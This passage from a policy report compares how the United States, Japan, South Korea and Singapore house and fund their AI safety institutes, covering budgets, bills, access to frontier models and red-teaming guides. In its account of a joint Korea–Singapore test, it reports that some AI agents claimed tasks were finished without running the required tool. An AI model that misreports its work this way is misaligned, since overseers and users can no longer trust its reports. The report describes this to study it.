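On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. CNA attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre six months earlier, or around April.

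The Associated Press then reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations. Their account does not mention the three officials or the two White House bosses described by The Information. But the two outlets relied on different people and describe the same shift, so some reporting line to the White House probably exists. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre, and neither outlet cites a published order.

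If the reported plan took effect, one of the centre's two bosses has already left. Matishak (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, that Cairncross was leaving as national cyber director. The administration first announced Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director, then said she could not serve in that role while awaiting Senate confirmation. Jay Clayton will fill the post for now, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. The centre's officials may therefore now answer in part to the head of the intelligence services, though nobody has reported this.

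### The budget

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the same amount in each of the two years before. According to Federal Budget IQ, legislators told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including a maximum of $10 million for work through the centre. The centre accounted for about half of one percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget that year.

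The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies pay for better technology, also lent the centre $10 million over two years. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half the loan to the year's appropriation. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year because it counts only the appropriation. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it runs out and normally has to be repaid.

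NIST's finances offer the centre limited protection. In January Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, complained that the administration's proposed budget for 2026 cut NIST by $325 million and removed 500 jobs from its laboratory programme (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*). Congress instead gave NIST $492 million more than the administration had requested. For 2027, however, the House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programmes, excluding local projects, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats list as a cut of $119 million. A cut of that size would make it hard for NIST's director to find extra money for the centre.

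The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies in the bill and supports AI research at NIST. Explanatory statements set out how Congress wants agencies to spend one year's money. They can raise the centre's budget or attach instructions to it, but they cannot make the centre permanent. The final amount for 2027 was probably still open in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* mentioned that another stopgap funding bill was in preparation. Stopgap bills usually hold agencies near the previous year's level.

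### The bills to put the centre into law

Obernolte argues that codification would provide continuity. In January he said it was unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency. On 18 June he introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the House Science Committee approved unanimously a week later.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that vote, would establish the centre within NIST under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would test American and foreign models, sign voluntary testing agreements with companies and help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, but it would have no regulatory powers.

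Several provisions deal with problems the centre has had:

- The director would take part in any discussion among agencies that the White House convenes on AI policy, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
- The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, with a ceiling tied to the vice president's salary.
- The centre could not publish information a company had shared without that company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities.

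The third provision gives developers a reason to share more, but it also gives them some control over what the public learns.

Money caused the most debate. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending up to that amount, so the centre would receive nothing until Congress also appropriated the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on experts.

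Transformer also attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that prevents bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Its sources said the rule stopped amendments before they were formally introduced, whereas Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered his and then withdrew it. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a larger sum, but warned against authorising the centre in a way that could delay the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. There was thus little opposition in the committee to a bigger budget, though $100 million would be almost twice the minimum that Congress set for all of NIST's AI work in 2026.

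The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, an earlier and more ambitious text that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives the amount as $100 million a year for three years. The draft would also have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it within the Commerce Department. The centre would have licensed and overseen private organisations that audit AI developers, a role much closer to regulation than anything it does now.

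| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
| Location | Inside NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Role | Voluntary testing and support for standards | Also licenses and oversees private auditors |
| Progress | Approved in committee on 25 June 2026 | Split into 11 separate bills |

H.R. 9363 addresses relocation only by authorising a study. Transformer describes the bill as calling for one, but the text says the commerce secretary "may" conduct it, so a secretary who wanted to keep the centre in NIST could decline. The study would consider only locations within the Commerce Department. According to two unnamed sources cited by Transformer, some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department.

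Neither route has produced a law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the bills split from the draft had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, but no vote had been reported by the start of that month. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

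Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill that took over the draft's safety rules, and may go ahead without Obernolte. This may not hurt the centre, since both parties supported codifying it in committee. The more serious threat is that codification gets tied to other disputes. The draft would also have overridden many state laws on AI development, and according to Transformer, that provision left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

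### Would a standards host protect neutrality?

A standards institute has good reasons to be neutral. Its reputation depends on accurate measurement, and it does not collect fines or promote products. H.R. 9363 builds on this by requiring the centre to follow NIST's internal review procedures for publications as far as practicable.

NIST's reputation did not prevent interference in 2026. The White House removed the centre's director and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, even though it was inside NIST and NIST's normal procedures were in place. A reputation can make interference embarrassing, but it does not give the host the power to refuse an instruction.

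Defenders of NIST could blame the lack of a statute and argue that Congress should codify the centre where it is, but H.R. 9363 would give it only limited protection. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish and require an annual report to Congress on its budget and priorities. Under the June text, however, the commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, and the director decides what to publish. A White House that disliked a director or a finding could therefore do much of what it did in 2026 without breaking the new law. The law would also expire after five years. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, it would have lasted through the change of president in January 2029 but not through the whole of the following term.

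NIST may have protected the centre's technical work better than its publications. Testing continued under three heads in 2026, and no one has publicly accused officials of changing a result. However, the Associated Press reports departures from the centre, and outsiders cannot check unpublished results. On this evidence, a standards institute is a good host for attracting staff and keeping tests going, but it does little to guarantee that anyone outside government sees the results.

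### Would another department be better?

The objection to housing the centre in the Commerce Department is that the department's purpose is to promote economic growth. A centre that finds dangerous flaws in American AI products could be unwelcome there, particularly since Lutnick made it the industry's main contact. This worry is partly why legislators have discussed housing it in other departments.

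The Commerce Department blocked the Mythos and Fable models, which suggests that growth is not its only concern. The treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff later pressed it to work with Anthropic to restore access, so at least some of the pressure to favour commerce came from elsewhere in government. Moving the centre to another department would not have removed that pressure.

The other possible hosts also have their own aims. The Energy Department is the strongest candidate because it has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could offer the centre secrecy and computing power. The Defense Department understands military uses of AI but is in a hurry to adopt the technology, and its AI office says its mission is to enable an "SI-First" military. An evaluator there could face pressure to approve models that its own department wants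 to buy, and it would probably publish even less. Commerce does have a conflict of interest, but that is a strong argument for moving the centre only if the new host has a smaller one.

### Would the White House bring influence?

One argument for linking the centre more closely to the White House is that the people deciding what to do about Mythos and Fable in the summer of 2026 paid little attention to it. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre. If its officials worked directly for the president's advisers, their findings might at least reach the people making decisions. The Associated Press reports that some people also expect a closer link to bring the centre greater prominence and perhaps more money.

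Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects instead that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks the public would lose even if the centre became more influential, because decisions about AI would rest on evidence that nobody outside government could examine.

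The timing of the reported arrangement gives the critics some support. If Lutnick invited the two White House officials to help run the centre in about April, their involvement began at roughly the time of Burns' removal and before the halt to publication. This does not show that either official caused those decisions, but it makes it harder to present the closer link as a remedy for White House neglect of the centre.

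The promised influence also depends on what the White House wants from testing. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. In September Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves, and his administration has not explained how it will check whether they do. The centre could do that checking, but Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn points out that if companies use internal teams and hired evaluators instead, the purpose of government testing is unclear.

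H.R. 9363 suggests a way for the centre to gain some influence in the White House while giving up less independence than it would by joining the president's staff. The director would have a statutory right to join White House discussions and send findings to the National Security Council, but would still formally belong to NIST. The White House would have to hear the findings, though it could still ignore them.

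## Japan: a cross-ministry institute inside a technology agency

Like the American centre, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) sits inside an existing technical agency, though its chain of command is more complicated. The Cabinet Office coordinates the twelve ministries and agencies that take part in the institute's work, but it does not supervise the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), where the institute's staff work.

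Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute in December 2023 and it opened on 14 February 2024, according to J-AISI (2024). Kenji Hiramoto, its first secretary general, said in Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026) that about six weeks were enough to set it up because officials were already drafting AI guidelines for business. In a July 2024 lecture, however, he said the institute had only begun to work in earnest in April.

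### IPA as host

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a public body with its own legal personality. It carries out policy for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency, which oversee it. Slides by Hiramoto describe IPA as both a think tank for technology policy and an organisation that implements that policy. It works on software, digital infrastructure, data, security and the training of IT specialists. J-AISI's English material from July 2026 calls IPA the Innovation Platform Agency, but its Japanese name has not changed.

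The government chose IPA partly for its security expertise. Hiramoto (平本, 2024) noted in *当日寄せられたご質問と回答*, a set of answers to a seminar audience, that IPA already had a security centre whose research covered AI. METI also expected to use the domestic and foreign contacts it had made through IPA, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. Housing the institute in an existing organisation made a quick start possible, as it had at NIST.

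### Who decides what

J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), an overview in Japanese, sets out the structure:

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison council | Senior officials from 12 ministries and agencies; five technical organisations | Discusses government policy on AI safety |
| Steering committee | J-AISI's executive director (chair), section-chief-level officials, the five organisations | Reviews J-AISI's plans and important projects |
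| Working groups | Companies, outside experts, ministries | Try out evaluation methods in particular fields |
| Secretariat | J-AISI's staff at IPA | Does the daily work |

The Cabinet Office runs the council. Under its March 2025 charter, the steering committee meets about once a month, and a working-level group of officials meets about once a week. If a matter before either group needs coordination among ministries, the secretariat asks the Cabinet Office for help.

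The council meets far less often. It held its third meeting on 26 March 2025, 13 months after the first, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025). By then the health, agriculture and transport ministries, whose industries use AI, had joined the ministries responsible for technology and security on the council.

The five technical organisations are IPA itself, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics and the research institute RIKEN. They signed a partnership agreement with J-AISI in August 2024. J-AISI (2025) lists their projects, including automated red-teaming over several turns of conversation at the National Institute of Informatics and research on adversarial attacks at RIKEN. The partners do joint research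 with J-AISI, but they also register their own projects with it so that it can publicise them together.

Companies take part in J-AISI's work through its working group on business demonstrations, which it set up in March 2025. The group has more than 30 participating organisations and four sub-groups, covering robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, also comes from industry and is still group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings, so she divides her time between the two roles.

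### From a red-teaming guide to a testing tool

J-AISI published the first edition of its red-teaming guide in 2024. Its staff then tried the method on a prototype AI system, and in March 2025 they published version 1.10 with detailed procedures and reports from the trial attached. The same month, they supplemented the guide with a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, drawn from academic papers and other publications.

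Companies still had to turn the guide into test questions and data, which takes specialist knowledge. In September 2025 J-AISI therefore released free, open-source software and datasets based on the red-teaming guide and its companion guide to evaluation perspectives, which covers what an evaluator should check. In October a task force of about ten companies began comparing the software with their needs. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the results in February 2026. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) schedules proposals for improvements from fiscal 2026, which began in April 2026.

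This is a sensible way to develop guidance, since each step dealt with a problem that users of the previous version were likely to meet. It is much slower than testing a new model, though some steps are quick. In February 2026, J-AISI was still consulting the public on a guide for chief AI officers, the executives who oversee a company's use of AI, and it published the guide in March.

### Guidance more than model tests

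The institute's first output was a "crosswalk", a document that matches the parts of Japan's AI guidelines for business with the corresponding parts of NIST's risk management framework. Hiramoto argued that coordinating frameworks in this way helps Japanese suppliers sell abroad and makes foreign products easier to use in Japan.

J-AISI also does standards work like NIST's in the United States. Members of its standards team help run Japan's national committee for international AI standards. They are also studying "joint certification", which would combine a check of the product with an audit of how the maker manages the product. They are studying this because software changes after sale, so a system that once passed a safety test may no longer be safe after several years of updates.

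J-AISI has come closest to publishing model evaluations through its multilingual testing. It took part in an exercise by the international network to evaluate language models across languages. The exercise produced a summary in February 2025 and a detailed report in June. This work is useful to Japan because safeguards that hold in English may fail in Japanese. But its main purpose was to improve evaluation methods, and the summary came about a year after J-AISI opened, nearly twice as long as Britain's institute took to publish its first technical results.

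J-AISI's annual report for fiscal 2025 describes guides, software, surveys and meetings, but no test of an unreleased model. Unlike Britain's simulated company networks, J-AISI's software is for businesses that want to check the AI systems they build or buy. Britain's approach is better for warning a government about a new danger, but J-AISI's is probably more useful to a hospital or manufacturer deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to use.

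### Access to frontier models in 2026

There is no public evidence that J-AISI had pre-deployment access to any frontier model in 2026. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, but its own account of the agreement mentions no right to test models before release. Such testing was still a goal two months later, when a policy committee of the Liberal Democratic Party, Japan's main ruling party, issued an emergency proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), calling for developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before announcing them.

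The memorandum did not get J-AISI the early access to Claude Mythos Preview that Britain's institute had. On 12 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Japan was still negotiating for access. The cybersecurity minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, said the government had to prepare countermeasures without it, according to Japan Today's *Japan seeks access to Anthropic AI amid cyberattack concerns*.

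Japan's government and some banks received access to Anthropic's latest model in early June. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reports the announcement of 3 June. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised the access during a visit in May. The access was early in the sense that the model was still not public, but it came eight weeks after the model was announced, and its stated purpose was to strengthen Japan's cyber defences. Using a model to find weaknesses in a bank's own systems is different from evaluating the model, and the article does not mention J-AISI.

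Anthropic's decision in September to offer Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first would have excluded J-AISI too. CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, relaying The Japan Times, had reported in July that the Japanese government hoped to see new models before their wide release by cooperating with foreign agencies and developers. In November, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported a narrower request to American AI companies, for data about weaknesses in software. This data would help Japan repair its systems, but it would not let J-AISI test the models that found the weaknesses.

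### Staff, money and legal basis

J-AISI had 25 or 26 staff in July 2024 and about 30 in March 2026. Around 20 of them worked full-time in early 2026, and around 10 also held posts elsewhere. According to J-AISI, the American centre has about 60 staff and Britain's institute about 200, though the New York Times' figure for Britain was half that.

The party committee proposed expanding J-AISI to 60 people, with Britain's institute as the benchmark. Every ministry would send staff, and J-AISI could pay outside experts more than civil servants earn. The committee also wanted the Cabinet Office to jointly supervise J-AISI's work and, with METI, provide stable operating grants. This would link control of funding more closely to control of policy, because the Cabinet Office currently coordinates AI safety policy while J-AISI's host agency answers to METI and the Digital Agency.

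On 23 December 2025, four days after the proposal, the cabinet adopted an AI basic plan that called for J-AISI to roughly double in size immediately and to evaluate AI models. J-AISI still had about 30 staff in March, and its July overview gives no new headcount. The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that the cabinet revised the plan on 14 July 2026 and again called for a substantial expansion of J-AISI's capabilities. J-AISI's annual report gives no total budget, and the party committee referred to a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 without naming a sum.

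The cabinet drew up the plan under Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September that year. J-AISI expects to provide technical support for government investigations under Article 16 of the law, for example into deepfakes and copyright infringement. But J-AISI is older than the law and, in its account of the law, cites no article that establishes or protects the institute. Its status as Japan's central institution for AI safety comes from a 2024 government strategy. A cabinet can revise a strategy or a plan without parliament, so J-AISI has less legal protection than South Korea's institute, which has a statutory basis.

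### Do twelve ministries help or hinder?

The case for the arrangement is that ministries are more likely to use advice they helped to shape. Some evidence supports this. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used J-AISI's catalogue of attacks as reference material for a committee on AI security. J-AISI also helps METI run the study group that updates the national AI guidelines for business. A body inside a single ministry might have found it harder to influence the others.

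J-AISI is not fully independent of the ministries that support it, since their officials sit on the committee that reviews its plans. This could matter a good deal if J-AISI found a serious flaw in a Japanese model that the government wanted to promote, though it matters little for a guide to data quality. No such case has become public.

The best evidence that the structure slows J-AISI down comes from its own annual report. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose partners have different rules and systems for handling information, and says that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. It has little reason to exaggerate this problem publicly, unless it hopes to persuade ministers to reform the structure.

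The council probably isn't the main cause, since it met only three times in its first 13 months. The different information rules seem a more serious obstacle to model testing, because a developer would want to know who could see its unreleased model and the results. Despite these problems, J-AISI has published many guides, which can wait a few weeks for comments in a way that pre-release tests often can't.

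The worry about seconded staff is plausible but harder to prove. J-AISI publishes no figures on turnover, and its leadership has been fairly stable. Murakami has led it since 2024, and when Suguru Nishimura took over as secretary general in 2026, Hiramoto stayed on as a deputy director. The institute has lasted through three prime ministers, but all three came from the same party. The current prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended the council's first meeting as science and technology minister.

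The expansion could make turnover a bigger problem. The party committee wants every ministry to second people to J-AISI, partly so that the ministries can develop their own AI safety experts, which requires the secondees to go back. This would spread knowledge through the government, but J-AISI would keep losing people it had trained, and frontier testing depends on staff who have tested earlier models and know how the tools behave. The proposal for higher pay is therefore at least as important as the target of 60 staff. J-AISI says limits on civil servants' pay and conditions already make recruitment difficult, and more secondees would not solve that problem.

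## South Korea and Singapore: institutes inside existing research organisations

South Korea and Singapore both placed AI evaluation in existing research organisations. South Korea built a new institute inside a large government laboratory, while Singapore added evaluation to the work of a university centre.

### A new institute inside ETRI

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a government-funded laboratory under South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, based in Daejeon. In May 2024 the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced that an AI safety institute would open at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). It opened six months later, on 27 November, in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that its first partners were 24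 companies, universities and research bodies, which joined through an agreement. Having an existing host did not make South Korea especially quick, since Japan's institute opened only about two months after it was announced.

Kim Myung-joo has directed the Korea AI Safety Institute from the start. At the opening he promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and said he wanted to clear obstacles for Korean AI companies going abroad (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). The institute divides its work into policy, assessment, research and collaboration. The policy staff study foreign rules, advise companies and support the safety subcommittee of the national AI committee. The assessment staff test Korean and foreign models to see whether they could help with hacking or biological weapons, how they behave as agents,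 and whether users can bypass their safeguards.

There are very few assessment staff. Kim Dong-won (김, 2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports figures from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party legislator who had asked the ministry and the institute for data:

| Country | Staff | Budget (won) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | 8.9 billion |
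| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 in 2026 | Over 80 billion, after a supplementary budget |
| United Kingdom | About 200, over 100 of them technical | About 121.6 billion |

The staff figures are not directly comparable. The Korean figure of six covers only technical staff in one office of the institute, while the Japanese figure of 31 covers nearly the whole institute, including people who do not test models. The American figure is also well below the 60 or so that the Japanese institute gives for its American counterpart. Budgets are a somewhat better guide, and the Korean institute's is about one-fourteenth of the British institute's.

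The institute is also short of equipment. It uses five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large models, and rents two of them from a private cloud company. Lee's office doubts that this is enough to test the largest models properly. At the usual eight chips per server, the institute has about 40. The government planned to supply about 1,000 advanced chips to the teams in its national AI model project in the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first half, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

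The plans for 2027 follow the same pattern. Park Jong-jin reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) that the science ministry intends to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust. Some of that gap is to be expected, since data centres cost far more than testers. But a few extra servers would add very little to a budget of that size, so their absence probably reflects priorities more than a lack of money.

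### Forty-two models and one detailed report

The institute evaluated 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, or about one every 12 days. It had six technical staff, so many of the tests were probably short and largely automated. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the kinds of test it had run on them, but no results. Results were published earlier for Kanana, a model made by the Korean internet company Kakao that the institute tested with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body.

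Publishing so little damaged the institute's credibility. ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026) reports that some people had begun to ask what the institute was doing. People in the industry suspected that it did not want to reveal how far Korean models, including those in the science ministry's own project, lagged behind foreign ones. This was speculation about its motives, but the institute had not published enough for anyone to refute it.

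On 15 June 2026, about 18 months after it opened, South Korea's institute released a detailed report on a joint test with Singapore. ZDNet Korea calls it effectively the institute's first report with specific figures and recommendations. Britain's institute published its first technical results after six and a half months.

Kim Myung-joo then promised to publish almost everything from future evaluations unless the developer refused, and said the institute might withhold a model's name if its developer asked. This is an improvement, but the most interesting results may still go unpublished, because a developer with a bad result has the most reason to refuse.

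The institute has also done work that is not public. It checked AI systems for Kakao and the National Assembly before deployment, and carried out safety evaluations for the national model project. Kim Myung-joo argues that South Korea needs its own tests because a model can be safe in English but less safe in Korean.

Access to foreign models before release remains the main gap. Google DeepMind signed a cooperation agreement with the science ministry in April 2026, OpenAI signed one with the institute on 17 June, and Anthropic signed one with the ministry a day later. The OpenAI agreement covers shared testing methods and joint evaluations using the institute's Korean-language data. The Anthropic agreement covers red-teaming of AI agents and tests of misuse in Korean.

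Despite these agreements, Kim Myung-joo said in a November interview that access was still a problem, and that companies do not let an evaluator test their models just because it wants to. He thinks South Korea will need both diplomacy and new rules to get access (Kim Dong-won (김, 2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

### What the AI Basic Act changed

South Korea has put its evaluation body into statute, which American legislators are still trying to do. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 is titled "AI Safety Institute" in the English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI (2026)). According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act tasks the science minister with providing for an institute that studies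 AI safety risks and cooperates with others on them.

The law gives the institute useful but limited protection. A minister would need the Assembly's consent to remove the institute from the law, but the government itself issues the enforcement decree that sets much of the detail. The draft decree that the ministry released for comment in November 2025 covered how it would designate and run the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. A government that had lost interest in the institute could therefore weaken it considerably without amending the Act, and could also cut its budget.

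Lee Jeong-heon argues that an institute attached to ETRI cannot recruit enough specialists or evaluate independently. He wants to amend the Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its own appointments. He may have a chance to do this, since the ministry has already begun an early review of the law (MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*).

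The best evidence of the institute's continuity is that it survived a change of government, and the statute had little to do with that. The institute opened under President Yoon Suk-yeol, whom the Constitutional Court removed from office in April 2025, and it kept the same director under his successor from the rival party, Lee Jae-myung. The Assembly had passed the Act by then, but it had not yet taken effect. The new government may have been more reluctant to close a body that was about to gain a legal basis, but it also had its own reasons to want such an institute.

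The law hasn't changed the institute's daily work much either. The 42 evaluations began a year before the Act took effect and continued afterwards. The Act does impose safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models, which officials describe as a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. These duties could make the institute's findings matter more. But as Kim Myung-joo explains its role, the institute supplies evidence and cannot approve or stop a release, so companies and the government decide what to do.

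### Singapore's university centre

Singapore had less to build than South Korea because its government designated an existing centre as the national AI safety institute in May 2024. Nanyang Technological University had opened the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022 with 50 million Singapore dollars from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital industry. The centre first worked on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing the people it describes.

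The centre therefore began its new role with researchers, a university to sign its contracts and an active grant. The 50 million dollars paid for the original research programme, so it is a poor guide to Singapore's annual spending on AI evaluation and cannot be compared with the Korean institute's 8.9 billion won a year.

IMDA handles much of the work with companies. Its main product is AI Verify, a testing framework that IMDA introduced in 2022, two years before Singapore had an AI safety institute. A company uses it to assess its own AI system through software tests and process checks. The software tests measure properties such as fairness (whether the system treats groups of people differently) and robustness (whether small changes to the input disrupt it). For the process checks, the company documents how it manages the system, who is accountable for it and when a person can step in.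 The two parts together cover 11 principles and produce a report, which does not certify that the system is safe.

The first version suited older kinds of AI that sort things or make predictions. In 2023 IMDA opened the software to everyone and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it, with technology companies among the members. In 2024 the foundation added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models.

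The university centre studies how to test AI, and IMDA turns testing into policy and into tools that companies can use. This is why sources disagree about which organisation hosts Singapore's institute. Some name the university, where the researchers work, while others name IMDA, which directs and funds much of the effort. Britain's institute does both jobs itself, building the Inspect software and using it on unreleased models.

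AI Verify has a weakness as a public safeguard, because companies that use it choose what to test and whether to show anyone the report. This matters less when a bank checks a loan model than when a developer tests a new model that might help people carry out cyber-attacks. Singapore needs independent tests of models that carry this kind of risk.

### Testing together

Singapore led the international network's multilingual exercise, a good example of what a research-led institute can do. The participants, who included South Korea, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them English, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They made new translations of the prompts, which came to more than 6,000 in total and covered five areas: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.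 Both a language model and people graded the answers.

The safeguards varied in strength by language and by type of harm. The automated grader also varied in reliability, which is arguably the more useful finding. An institute that relied on it alone could mistake a grading error for a weakness in the model. The exercise needed speakers of many languages, careful translation and time, which a group of research bodies can supply. Both models were open-weight, so the work required no secret information or early access.

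In the first half of 2026, South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary, legitimate requests. Agents can often do this by looking up information they do not need, passing it to the wrong person or disclosing it in public. The two institutes found that agents that were good at completing tasks were not reliably good at protecting data. Some agents also reported tasks as finished without running the required tool.

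A grader that reads only the agent's final message will miss the second failure and mark the task as done, so the evaluator has to check what the agent did. The report labels the models only as A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent cannot use it to find out which to avoid.

### Does a research host provide a head start?

In theory, an evaluation body housed in a research organisation has scientists, computers and contracts from its first day. Singapore came close to this, as it had already red-teamed a leading model by 2024.

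The Korean case is less encouraging. ETRI is a large laboratory, yet almost two years after the institute opened, it still had only six technical evaluators and rented some of its servers. A host's resources help only if the host or its ministry assigns them to the new body. The Korean institute was new and had to compete for researchers and grant money, while Singapore's centre already controlled its own.

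The Korean institute has benefited from its standing as a research body in other ways. In February 2026 it held a three-day security workshop with RAND and MITRE, two American research organisations, with support from the US State Department. ZDNet Korea's *[현장] "AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"…AI안전연구소, 미국 랜드·마이터와 전략 공조* reports that about 60 people came, from 17 companies and four other institutions, and that the American specialists offered companies individual advice. Companies may speak more freely about their weaknesses at such an event than to a ministry.

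Housing an evaluation body in a research organisation also has drawbacks. Academic careers depend on papers, which take months to write and review, while a developer may give testers only a week or two with a model. A centre funded by project grants may also lose a good engineer between one grant and the next, even if the government still wants the work. A permanent budget line, such as the one Lee Jeong-heon wants for the Korean institute, would ease this funding problem, but a host's prestige does not.

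The institutes' distance from ministers has mattered less than one might expect. The Korean science ministry itself negotiated two of the three agreements with developers, much as a British minister lobbied Washington on behalf of his country's institute. But the ministry can only make requests of developers, not compel them, and Anthropic's initial limits on Mythos 5.1 also excluded South Korea and Singapore.

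Handling classified material is a harder problem, particularly for Singapore. A university has visitors and international students and publishes its research, so it is an awkward place to keep intelligence about attackers. The Korea AI Safety Institute is somewhat better placed. Its *AI Safety Policy* lists responding to national security risks among the institute's tasks. The institute has also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. Kim Myung-joo wants this mainly so that an AI that misbehaves during a test cannot damage other systems. The facility would be valuable for that, but staff would still need clearance before the intelligence services shared classified material with them.

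### When the host also builds AI

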